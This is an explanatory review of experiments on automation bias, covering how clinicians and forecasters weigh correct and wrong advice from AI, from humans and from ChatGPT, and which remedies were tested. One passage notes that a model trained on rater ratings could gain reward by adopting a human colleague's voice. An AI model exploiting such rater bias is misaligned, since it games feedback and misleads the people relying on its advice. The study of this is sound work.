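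In some cases, physicians might have made the same errors without any advice. Gaube and colleagues deliberately included X-rays with disease behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where readers often miss it. A physician who overlooks a hernia behind the heart will probably accept advice that the X-ray is normal, but might have called it normal anyway. Another case was hard for both groups whether the advice was right or wrong. The setting may also have encouraged errors, since the experiment took about 10 to 15 minutes and no patient's treatment depended on it.

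### Ratings and decisions

Before settling on a diagnosis, physicians answered four questions about the advice on a scale from 1 to 7: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. The quality rating was the average of the four answers.

The radiologists, who were the task experts, were clearly the better raters here. Inaccuracy lowered their ratings by 1.00 point and the other physicians' by 0.40. Based on the published standard errors, the difference of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.17, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

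The AI label lowered radiologists' ratings by 0.53 points and other physicians' ratings by 0.22, but only the radiologists' drop was statistically significant. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human advice over an algorithm's, and algorithm appreciation is the opposite preference. Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists showed aversion. But the two effects differ by 0.31 points with a standard error of about 0.22, so the experiment doesn't establish that radiologists were more averse to AI than the other physicians.

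The label had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group, but the margins of error are wide enough that one label could have roughly doubled the odds of a correct decision. The label affected the radiologists' ratings much more clearly than their decisions.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that the change in ratings may have been too small to alter a decision, that the ratings may not have reflected what radiologists believed, or that some radiologists gave the answers they thought they ought to give. Another explanation is that two of the four questions were about the source rather than the advice, so a radiologist who distrusted AI in general could give CHEST-AI low marks while finding nothing wrong with its reading of the X-ray. An average of all four ratings would therefore almost inevitably depend on the named source.

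The difference matters for training because developers usually collect ratings. Labeling advice as coming from AI lowered radiologists' ratings about half as much as errors in the advice did. A model trained on such ratings could therefore gain about half as much by sounding like a colleague instead of a machine as by correcting a wrong diagnosis. The risk comes from features that vary between answers, such as a first-person clinical voice. A penalty that fell equally on every answer would not create this risk, because training depends on which answers score higher than others.

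A developer could instead ask raters whether they would act on an answer. These results suggest that this would reduce the label's influence but would not solve the larger problem of raters accepting bad advice, which the radiologists did half the time. Recording only whether raters accept an answer would also hide their doubts. Physicians in both groups were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones.

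### Follow-ups with the same X-rays

A second experiment also found a split between ratings and decisions, but in a different form. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 117 internal and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists reviewed the same cases with the same two source labels. This time all the advice was correct, and half of it came with arrows pointing to the relevant part of the X-ray. The analysis covers six of the eight cases, because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to point to, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

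The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the internal and emergency physicians, which was statistically significant, and by 3.4 points among the radiologists, which was not. The arrows also raised the internal and emergency physicians' quality ratings by 0.24 points. In the combined sample, physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. The difference was about 4 percentage points for the internal and emergency physicians and 3 for the radiologists, and neither was significant on its own.

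The label no longer had a detectable effect on the ratings. According to the paper's summary, physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the difference in its regression was 0.03 points (p = 0.77). In 2021, the label had changed radiologists' ratings without detectably changing their decisions, whereas in 2023 it was physicians' decisions that changed. Radiologists also reported more confidence in their diagnosis, by 0.32 points, when the advice came from the AI. Apparently either ratings or decisions can change without the other, so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

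Gaube and colleagues suspect that the radiologists' aversion disappeared because this AI made no mistakes. They compared physicians' average ratings of correct advice without arrows, which were 4.96 for the AI in the first study and 5.28 in the second, but about 5.27 for the human in both. Their explanation would fit earlier research in which people forgave an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. But the studies recruited different physicians two years apart, so something else may have changed.

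When all the advice is correct, a physician who accepts all of it scores 100%. The arrows may have helped the internal medicine and emergency physicians see the disease, or they may have made the advice look better supported. The data can't separate these explanations.

In 2022 a team based mainly at Johns Hopkins University came closer to separating them. It showed the same eight cases to 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, and again gave wrong advice on two of the cases. All the advice supposedly came from an AI. Along with the advice, some physicians saw boxes around the suspicious part of the X-ray, and others saw a typical X-ray of the proposed disease for comparison.

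When the advice was correct, physicians gave the right diagnosis in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, they did so in 23.6% and 26.1% of cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Boxes also led physicians to accept advice sooner, whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that at least part of the boxes' benefit came from making physicians more willing to accept the advice, which helps only when the advice is right. The AI also stated a confidence level, which the researchers picked at random. With correct advice, the boxes helped internal and emergency physicians only when the stated confidence was high, and helped radiologists only when it was low.

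The low scores on wrong advice partly reflect stricter scoring, since a physician now had to name the right diagnosis, not just reject the wrong one. Some physicians would have missed the right diagnosis even without the wrong advice. In a case of a broken rib, only 54% gave the right diagnosis even when the advice named it. This study also had no group without advice.

Two earlier patterns did recur. Wrong advice lowered usefulness ratings by 1.23 points among radiologists, on a scale from −4 to 4, but by only 0.39 among the other physicians. The type of explanation also changed physicians' decisions without detectably changing their usefulness ratings. A developer who asked these physicians which explanations they preferred would have missed the effect on their diagnoses.

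### Advice that professionals discounted

Rejecting advice can also be a mistake. In the last experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 301 lay people recruited online and 70 US national security professionals made four estimates, saw advice and then revised their estimates. They guessed a person's weight from a photograph and gave the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. Everyone saw the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

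Lay people gave more weight to the advice when it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, less than the 30% usual in studies of advice-taking. Overall, the two groups differed by about 0.60 standard deviations in the weight they gave to advice. Logg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did.

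The professionals' caution made them less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice came from people, but the lay people did better when it came from an algorithm. The measure was the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. For a yes-or-no event, it is twice the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

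The table shows how discounting advice changes the final forecasts and their Brier scores on two questions, using several weights for the advice. The advice and outcomes are real, but the forecaster's first estimates are invented. On the Tesla question, the first estimate is 70% and the advice was 20%. Tesla delivered 76,230 cars, so the event did not happen. On the cyber question, the first estimate is 40% and the advice was only 12%, but the sanctions came two days before the deadline.

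| Weight of advice | Tesla forecast | Tesla error | Cyber forecast | Cyber error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.98 | 40% | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 | 26% | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.08 | 12% | 1.55 | 0.81 |

Giving the Tesla advice a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5 raises a forecaster's error from 0.41 to 0.72. On the cyber question, the lower weight reduces the error. A weight of 0.5 has the lowest average error of the four weights because it never relies entirely on either opinion. Logg and colleagues cite the general result that when advice comes from one randomly chosen person, averaging it with one's own estimate is usually best. Advice that pools many people's estimates deserves more weight than that, unless the person receiving it knows a lot more than those people do.

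Lay people also discount advice too heavily, though less than the professionals did. In another experiment, with 671 people, Logg and colleagues said that an algorithm had based its estimate on the guesses of 314 others. Participants moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward the algorithm's, although they would have done better to adopt it outright.

It isn't clear that expertise caused the difference between the two groups. Nearly all the professionals were men, and they were older on average, while the lay group was about evenly split between men and women. The professionals reported making forecasts at work more often than the lay people did, but their average was only 3.73 on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day). The analysis of advice-taking also pooled all four tasks, two of which had nothing to do with national security. The accuracy result rests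 on three events, and the cyber advice would have looked excellent if the sanctions had come a few days later.

Overconfidence is a plausible reason why national security officials give little weight to advice. When Logg and colleagues let lay participants choose which forecast would determine their bonus, 88% preferred an algorithm's forecast to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found that national security officials were overconfident and that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. If overconfidence is the cause, the same training should lead them to give advice more weight, which would be easy to test.

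### Labels and what they are compared with

Radiologists marked an AI down and lay people listened to an algorithm more, but these results don't establish that experts dislike algorithms and lay people like them, because the human advisers were different. The radiologists compared the AI with an experienced radiologist who had a strong record, while most of the lay experiments compared the algorithm with other ordinary people. When 202 lay participants guessed how heavy a person was, for example, they gave the advice a weight of 0.45 if it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if it came from previous participants.

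*Theory of Machine* (Logg, 2017), an earlier working paper by one member of the same team, suggests that people's preference for an algorithm depends heavily on whom it is compared with. Its lay participants preferred a human expert to an algorithm on both objective questions and matters of taste. Algorithm appreciation may therefore mean only that people trust a calculation more than a stranger's guess, and lay people might also have preferred Dr. Johnson to CHEST-AI.

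In a smaller experiment, university students found information labelled as AI-generated about as helpful as information labelled as human-written. Li, Chen and Demartini (2026), in *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, gave 30 students, half of them studying chemical or environmental engineering, information on eight public controversies, four of which involved chemistry. For four of the eight topics, the researchers labelled AI text as human-written and human text as AI-generated. All the texts had passed a fact check, though, so the experiment can't show whether either label would have made students accept something false.

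### Seeing the advice first

The physicians and the security professionals both had relevant expertise, but the physicians accepted much of the bad advice, while the security professionals made too little use of advice that would have helped them. This may be partly because the security professionals wrote down an estimate before they saw the advice, and people tend to defend an opinion they have stated. The physicians in the 2021 study saw the advice from the start. Gaube and colleagues suggest that it may have anchored them to one diagnosis and led them to look for features that fitted it. They note that in practice, physicians usually ask a colleague only after looking at the case themselves.

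The students in Li and colleagues' experiment also stated an opinion first. On chemical topics, those without a background in the subject relied on the material's conclusions because they couldn't work through the evidence, but they still tended to keep their initial view.

Looking at the evidence first does not seem to be enough to protect people from wrong advice. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, physicians opened the X-ray before the advice appeared, but they still gave the right diagnosis in only about a quarter of the cases with wrong advice. They had not recorded a diagnosis of their own, so they had no earlier answer to defend. They also had to accept or reject a diagnosis, while forecasters could move a few points toward the advice.

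An experiment could settle this by asking half of the physicians to write down a diagnosis before seeing the advice. Their first answers would also provide the missing measure of how accurately they diagnose without advice. Ordinary rating work resembles the 2021 X-ray task because raters also see the answer first. Developers could ask raters to answer the question themselves first, but each rating would take much longer, and the forecasting results suggest that some experts would then mark down good answers for disagreeing with their own.

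## Radiologists with different years of experience given wrong AI findings

Radiologists rejected bad advice about chest X-rays more often than other physicians did, but on average they still accepted about half of it. The most experienced radiologists generally followed wrong AI findings less often than beginners did. In some experiments they almost never followed them, but in others they still made many errors. The groups of senior radiologists were often very small.

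### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

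| Experience | Readers | Correct category, AI right | Correct category, AI wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. It also reports that the very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in the field.

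On the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, the average inexperienced reader chose the right category about 2.4 times and the average very experienced reader about 5.5 times. The published spread of scores implies a standard error of about 6 percentage points for this 25.7-point difference, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even with only five very experienced readers. The inexperienced and moderately experienced groups differed by only 5 points, which could easily be chance. They did differ in how strongly they leaned toward suggested categories that were too high. The score for this averaged 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

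The senior readers may have deferred less, or they may simply have been better at reading mammograms. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations because, as Diagnostic Imaging reports, Dratsch and colleagues had no comparison with reading without AI. A simple model gives a rough idea, though. Suppose that a reader adopts the AI's category in a share *d* of cases and otherwise judges alone, choosing correctly with probability *p*:

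Accuracy with a right suggestion = d + (1 − d) × p

Accuracy with a wrong suggestion = (1 − d) × p

The difference between the two is *d*. By this model's estimate, the inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers adopted the AI's category in 60%, 57% and 37% of cases, and were right 49%, 57% and 72% of the time when they judged for themselves. The very experienced readers were thus both more skilled and less deferential. The model assumes that the two sets of mammograms were equally hard and that readers adopted wrong suggestions as often as right ones. The second assumption is doubtful for the very experienced readers, who presumably noticed some of the mistakes.

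The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI was right, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases would learn little about how differently they perform when the AI is wrong.

### False alarms and missed findings

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans. They read every scan once with commercial AI software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the software had wrongly marked something as an aneurysm, such as a harmless loop in a vessel. Before starting, the radiologists saw five sample cases in which the AI was right, and they were told to look at its marks before the original images.

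The readers rated each stretch of artery on a four-point scale from "certainly not present" to "certainly present". The table shows how many "certainly not present" ratings they gave where the false alarms were.

| Experience | Readers | Rated clearly normal without AI | Rated clearly normal with false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 3 | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 3 | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
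| Very experienced | 3 | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Each group's 30 ratings came from only three readers, who gave ten each. At least two of the inexperienced readers must therefore have contributed to the fall of 12, but a fourth reader might have behaved quite differently. Among the very experienced readers, individual ratings could have moved in opposite directions and left the total unchanged. These three were also certified neuroradiologists, whereas the moderately experienced readers were general radiologists, so both specialist training and years of practice may explain their steadiness.

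All three groups rated the sites about equally without AI, but the beginners may have rated some "clearly normal" because they overlooked an irregularity, not because they recognised a harmless vessel. Without AI, they missed 31% of the real aneurysms, compared with 3% and 6% in the other groups. If so, they had to judge those irregularities for the first time when the AI marked them.

The false alarms affected decisions as well as confidence. Inexperienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times at these sites with AI and nine times without it. But the AI also raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%, so trusting its marks was a good way to find them in this set. Kim and colleagues did not test how readers respond when the AI misses an aneurysm.

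In another experiment, the AI's misses did more harm than its false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that a team led by Yan Chen had ten readers interpret mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. When the AI gave a false alarm, their median specificity, the share of normal mammograms they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. The readers may have taken a weak alarm as reassurance. On one normal mammogram, the AI marked three areas with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who marked something suspicious fell from six to two. But the session without AI always came first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

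### How easy the mistake is to see

Readers with much less experience than Dratsch and colleagues' senior group have resisted wrong advice better. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and residents were randomly assigned to see a correct or a wrong one. Wrong estimates reduced correct management decisions from 77.3% to 45.3% among residents in their first three years, but only from 90.7% to 89.3% among those in their last two.

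A few years of residency probably don't protect people better than 15 years of practice. The residents read descriptions that already named the findings, so they did not have to detect anything in an image. The wrong estimates were also 33 to 80 percentage points away from the correct ones, which is hard to miss for someone who knows what the described findings usually mean. Advanced residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 for early-stage residents. Experience probably helps most when the advice contradicts something the reader can plainly see, much as neuroscientists recognised irrelevant neuroscience.

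### Pathologists who had already given an estimate

A pathology experiment seems to show much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people working in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. More than half of the participants had over 15 years' experience. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI's predictions. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumor cells.

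In 38 of the 560 AI-supported assessments (about 7%), a pathologist whose first estimate was on the correct side of the 25% line switched to the wrong side, matching an incorrect AI prediction. In another 29, a pathologist switched from the wrong side to the correct one, matching a correct prediction. The estimates still improved on average, with the typical error falling from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points. The two measures can differ because a pathologist who moves from 80% to 60% can become much more accurate without crossing the line, while one who moves from 27% to 23% can cross it with almost no change in accuracy.

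The study had no second round without AI, so some of the 38 changes may have been unrelated to the AI. People who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, and near the threshold even a small difference is enough to count as a change.

The same gap affects the estimate of how much weight participants gave the AI. In a statistical model of participants' final estimates, Rosbach and colleagues found a weight of 0.55 for the participant's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's prediction. They interpret the second number as anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information received. But looking at the image again would also move many people's estimates closer to the prediction of a reasonably accurate AI. Suppose the true share is 40%, a pathologist first says 20%, and the AI predicts 45%. If the pathologist ignores the AI, looks again and says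 35%, the weight of advice is still (35 − 20) ÷ (45 − 20) = 0.6.

The AI's prediction had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference could reflect good judgment about when to follow the AI, but a second look without AI could produce a similar pattern, because people whose first estimate was far off have more room to improve.

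More experienced radiologists relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. Only two participants had less than five years of experience, so the experiment provides little evidence about beginners.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The experiments differed in almost everything that affects a figure like the 7%, so we can't conclude from it that pathologists resist wrong advice better than radiologists.

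| | Dratsch and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Rosbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's own answer | None without AI | In a separate session, before or after | Two weeks earlier |
| Steps to build trust | Ten correct suggestions | Five correct sample cases | None beyond a general practice session |
| AI errors | 12 of 40 suggestions | False alarms on 10 of 20 scans | Substantial errors on about half the images |
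| What the percentage counts | Right answers among cases with wrong suggestions | "Clearly normal" ratings among false alarms | Changes from right to wrong among all AI-supported assessments |

Inexperienced readers in the mammography experiment were wrong on about 80% of the mammograms with a wrong AI suggestion, or an average of 9.6 out of 12. Those errors amount to 24% of all 40 mammograms. Neither percentage measures how many of the errors the AI caused.

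Likewise, most of the 560 pathology assessments probably could not have counted as harmful changes, because the AI was right or the first estimate was already wrong. If the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for ten of the 20 images, at most 280 assessments could have gone from right to wrong, and the rate of harmful changes among those would be at least 14%. If the AI was on the wrong side for only four images, the rate would be at least 34%.

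In the mammography experiment, the AI was right in the first ten cases but only 70% of the time after that. Someone with no prior view of an AI's accuracy who saw it succeed ten times in a row could reasonably expect it to be right about 92% of the time, by a standard rule that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. So the readers may have deferred too much partly because the first ten cases were misleading. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews studies of clinicians using AI and concludes that they do not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on it is.

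### Answering before seeing the AI

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, tested whether it helps to answer before seeing an AI's recommendation by varying the order on the same task. They recruited six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, and altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it first. When they had already answered, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

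Answering before seeing the AI's finding made little difference here. The margin of error is at least ten percentage points either way, so a modest benefit is still possible. But the first figure includes mistakes that readers would have made alone, while the second includes only correct answers that readers gave up. The AI may therefore have influenced readers at least as much when they answered first.

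In the forecasting experiment, by contrast, professionals held firmly to their first estimates. The size of the disagreement may explain this. A radiologist hesitating between two neighbouring categories can easily accept the other one, while a forecaster who said 70% would have to make a much larger change to accept advice of 20%.

The most experienced pair followed the wrong recommendation less often than the least experienced pair, both when it came first (30.0% versus 41.7%) and when it came second (28.3% versus 38.3%). Each group had two readers, so this is weak evidence about the effect of experience.

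Heat maps of the areas that had influenced the AI cut both overall rates to about 17%. This is surprising, because boxes around suspicious areas did not help physicians spot wrong advice in the Johns Hopkins X-ray experiment. The session with heat maps always came last, so the readers may have learned to be wary by then. If the maps still reflected the AI's original recommendation, they may also have revealed that the displayed category was wrong.

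*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, also recorded answers before and after AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). Because everyone answered before seeing the feedback, the study can't show whether answering first protected them.

### Deference and anchoring

A wrong suggestion can influence a reader through deference or anchoring. In deference, the reader accepts a category because they trust its source, either because the system has been right before or because they think commercial software ought to be good. Anchoring can happen without that trust. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people's estimates moved toward a number even though it was irrelevant. The suggestion can also come from a person. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes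 radiologists who rely too much on an earlier report, whether their own or a colleague's.

The drop in cancer detection when the AI missed a tumor looks more like deference than anchoring. The AI had marked nothing at the tumor for readers to anchor on, but a reader who trusts the software may take the absence of a mark as a sign that the area is normal. Many of Kim and colleagues' readers assumed that the software's makers had designed it to miss very little. Some said that in practice they might order a follow-up for an AI finding they doubted, for fear of legal consequences, which would mean deferring to the AI without believing it.

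A suggested tumor percentage is the most likely of these to work as an anchor, since it gives the reader a number to adjust from. A suggested BI-RADS category may or may not work as one. The ten correct suggestions in the mammography experiment probably increased deference, but every reader saw them, so the size of the increase is unknown.

An AI mark can also change a reader's mind for a good reason, by pointing to something they had overlooked. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed a BI-RADS category after seeing the AI's result said it had shown them something they overlooked about as often as they said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

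Researchers could measure anchoring and deference separately by dividing readers into three groups. One group would see a wrong category attributed to an AI with a good record, another would see the same category but be told that a computer had picked it at random, and the third would see no suggestion. If accuracy were 70% without a suggestion, 60% with the random one and 40% with the AI's, anchoring would account for 10 points of the drop and deference for the other 20. Telling readers how often the AI errs should reduce deference but would do little against anchoring, which can affect people even when they know the suggestion is random.

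## Physicians and patients given wrong chatbot advice

A chatbot gives a physician paragraphs of argument in the language a colleague would use, whereas the software in the scan experiments gave radiologists a mark, a category or a percentage. Sánchez considers it plausible that such fluent, assured text worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Researchers have tested whether physicians and lay readers notice when a chatbot's medical advice is wrong. Both groups accepted a good deal of poor advice, but the experiments measured such different things that they reveal little about how the two groups differ.

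### Errors in three of six cases

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. For each patient, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and conventional reference sources.

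Half of the physicians had access to ChatGPT's recommendations as written. For the other half, the team inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

Three reviewers then graded the answers without knowing which advice each physician had seen. They gave credit for reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, following the rules in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025).

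| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Up to three plausible diagnoses | 1 each |
| Findings that support or oppose a diagnosis | 1 if partly correct, 2 if fully correct |
| Final diagnosis | 1 if reasonable, 2 if the most correct |
| Up to three next steps | 1 if partly correct, 2 if fully correct |

If the findings for and against each diagnosis earn separate points, a perfect answer is worth 23 points, and the final diagnosis accounts for only 2 of them. A physician could therefore name the right disease and still lose many points for copying bad arguments.

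Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Final diagnosis accuracy was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These differences are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Flawed advice can't have affected those who never opened ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did may have been closer to 40 points. Both estimates are rough, but the published average probably understates how much a wrong recommendation hurt the performance of a physician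 who read it.

Scores also varied much more with flawed advice (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7). Some physicians may have caught errors that badly misled others, or a few of the inserted errors may have been much harder to catch than the rest.

The trial's abstract gives no results by experience, and 44 physicians were too few to show much about its effect. The published interval implies a standard error of about 3 points. If the physicians were split into a junior half and a senior half, the standard error of the difference between their losses would be about 6 points, so a difference of less than about 12 points could easily be chance. Doctors with only provisional registration could also take part, and the vignettes were not limited to one specialty. The participants were therefore a mixture of task experts and adjacent experts, and the same physician may have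 been a task expert on one case and an adjacent expert on another.

### Wrong information from any source

Both groups in this trial had access to ChatGPT's advice, and only the content of that advice differed. The trial therefore shows that errors in the advice lowered physicians' scores, but not whether deference to a machine contributed, because wrong information can harm a physician's reasoning whatever its source.

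A recommendation that presents the wrong finding as decisive will draw attention to that finding whether or not the reader trusts computers. The X-ray experiment also fits this view, since labeling the advice as coming from CHEST-AI or Dr. Johnson made no detectable difference to physicians' decisions.

To test whether attributing wrong advice to a chatbot makes it more harmful, researchers would have to present the same flawed text under different names. One group would be told it came from ChatGPT, another that it came from a senior colleague, and a third would work without advice. Suppose these groups averaged 55%, 65% and 80% on the altered cases. This would mean that wrong advice from a colleague lowered scores by 15 points, and attributing it to ChatGPT lowered them by another 10. If the first two groups scored the same, the effect should not be called automation bias. Everyone given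 advice would have to read it. Otherwise, the scores might differ only because physicians opened a colleague's note more often than a chatbot's.

The group without advice would also show whether flawed advice is worse than none, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to use a chatbot. In an earlier imaging experiment with such a baseline, predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy below it, to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

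A physician may approve a wrong answer out of deference to the machine or because the argument is convincing. The difference matters less to developers, because the reward model is trained on the approval in either case, and more for choosing a remedy. Hiding the source might reduce deference, but a physician misled by the argument needs better information about the case.

### Training and warning lights

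Physicians in the GPT-4o trial were still susceptible to flawed advice after 20 hours of AI literacy training. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points, or 25. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians, also recruited only people with training.

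Some evidence suggests that training helps people benefit from AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, and contrasts it with more recent work in which the benefits may be larger when training accompanies access. But using good advice and rejecting bad advice are different skills, and a course that mainly taught people to trust the tool could improve the first while weakening the second. A fair test would randomly assign physicians to take the course before or after the experiment and give everyone both right and wrong recommendations.

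The same Lahore team has since tried warning physicians as they read the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training into two groups. Both groups diagnosed six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the vignettes. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, followed by a rating of each recommendation and a coloured light.

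*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, set the light's colour by averaging confidence ratings for the recommendation from three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, for example, ratings of 60%, 75% and 90% would average 75% and produce a red light.

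Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. That is encouraging, but the true benefit could be too small to matter much. The two trials also used different ChatGPT models and physicians, so we can't conclude that the signals recovered half of the earlier 14-point loss.

The abstract also combines the flawed and correct recommendations in one score. The lights may have helped physicians recognise the errors, or they may have made physicians more suspicious of every recommendation. Because half the recommendations were wrong, general suspicion could have raised the score, which it would not do with a chatbot that is usually right. Separate results for flawed and correct recommendations would distinguish between these explanations.

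A red light is also more than a nudge, because it shows the physician that three models rated this particular recommendation as doubtful. How well that works outside the trial depends on whether those models make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. The researchers inserted the trial's errors by hand, and a model may detect a planted error more easily than one it would have made itself. If all three models get a question wrong, the light could be green, and the physician would see an apparent consensus for a wrong answer, which is itself an authority cue.

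### The format of the explanation

Another possible remedy is to show physicians the reasoning so that they can check it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real patients from a brief description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without advice, and three others saw advice from GPT-4. Of these three, one group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third saw a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

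| Format of advice | First-choice diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Where the last column has two figures, the lower is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation and the higher is for wrong diagnoses with an incorrect explanation. No step-by-step argument paired a correct explanation with a wrong diagnosis.

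The step-by-step format brought the largest gain. Radiologists who saw it followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis, while those who saw ranked lists did so more than twice as often. Physicians often set out difficult cases as ranked lists themselves, so the lists may have looked more professional or thorough. Seeing four alternatives might also persuade a reader that somebody has already considered them.

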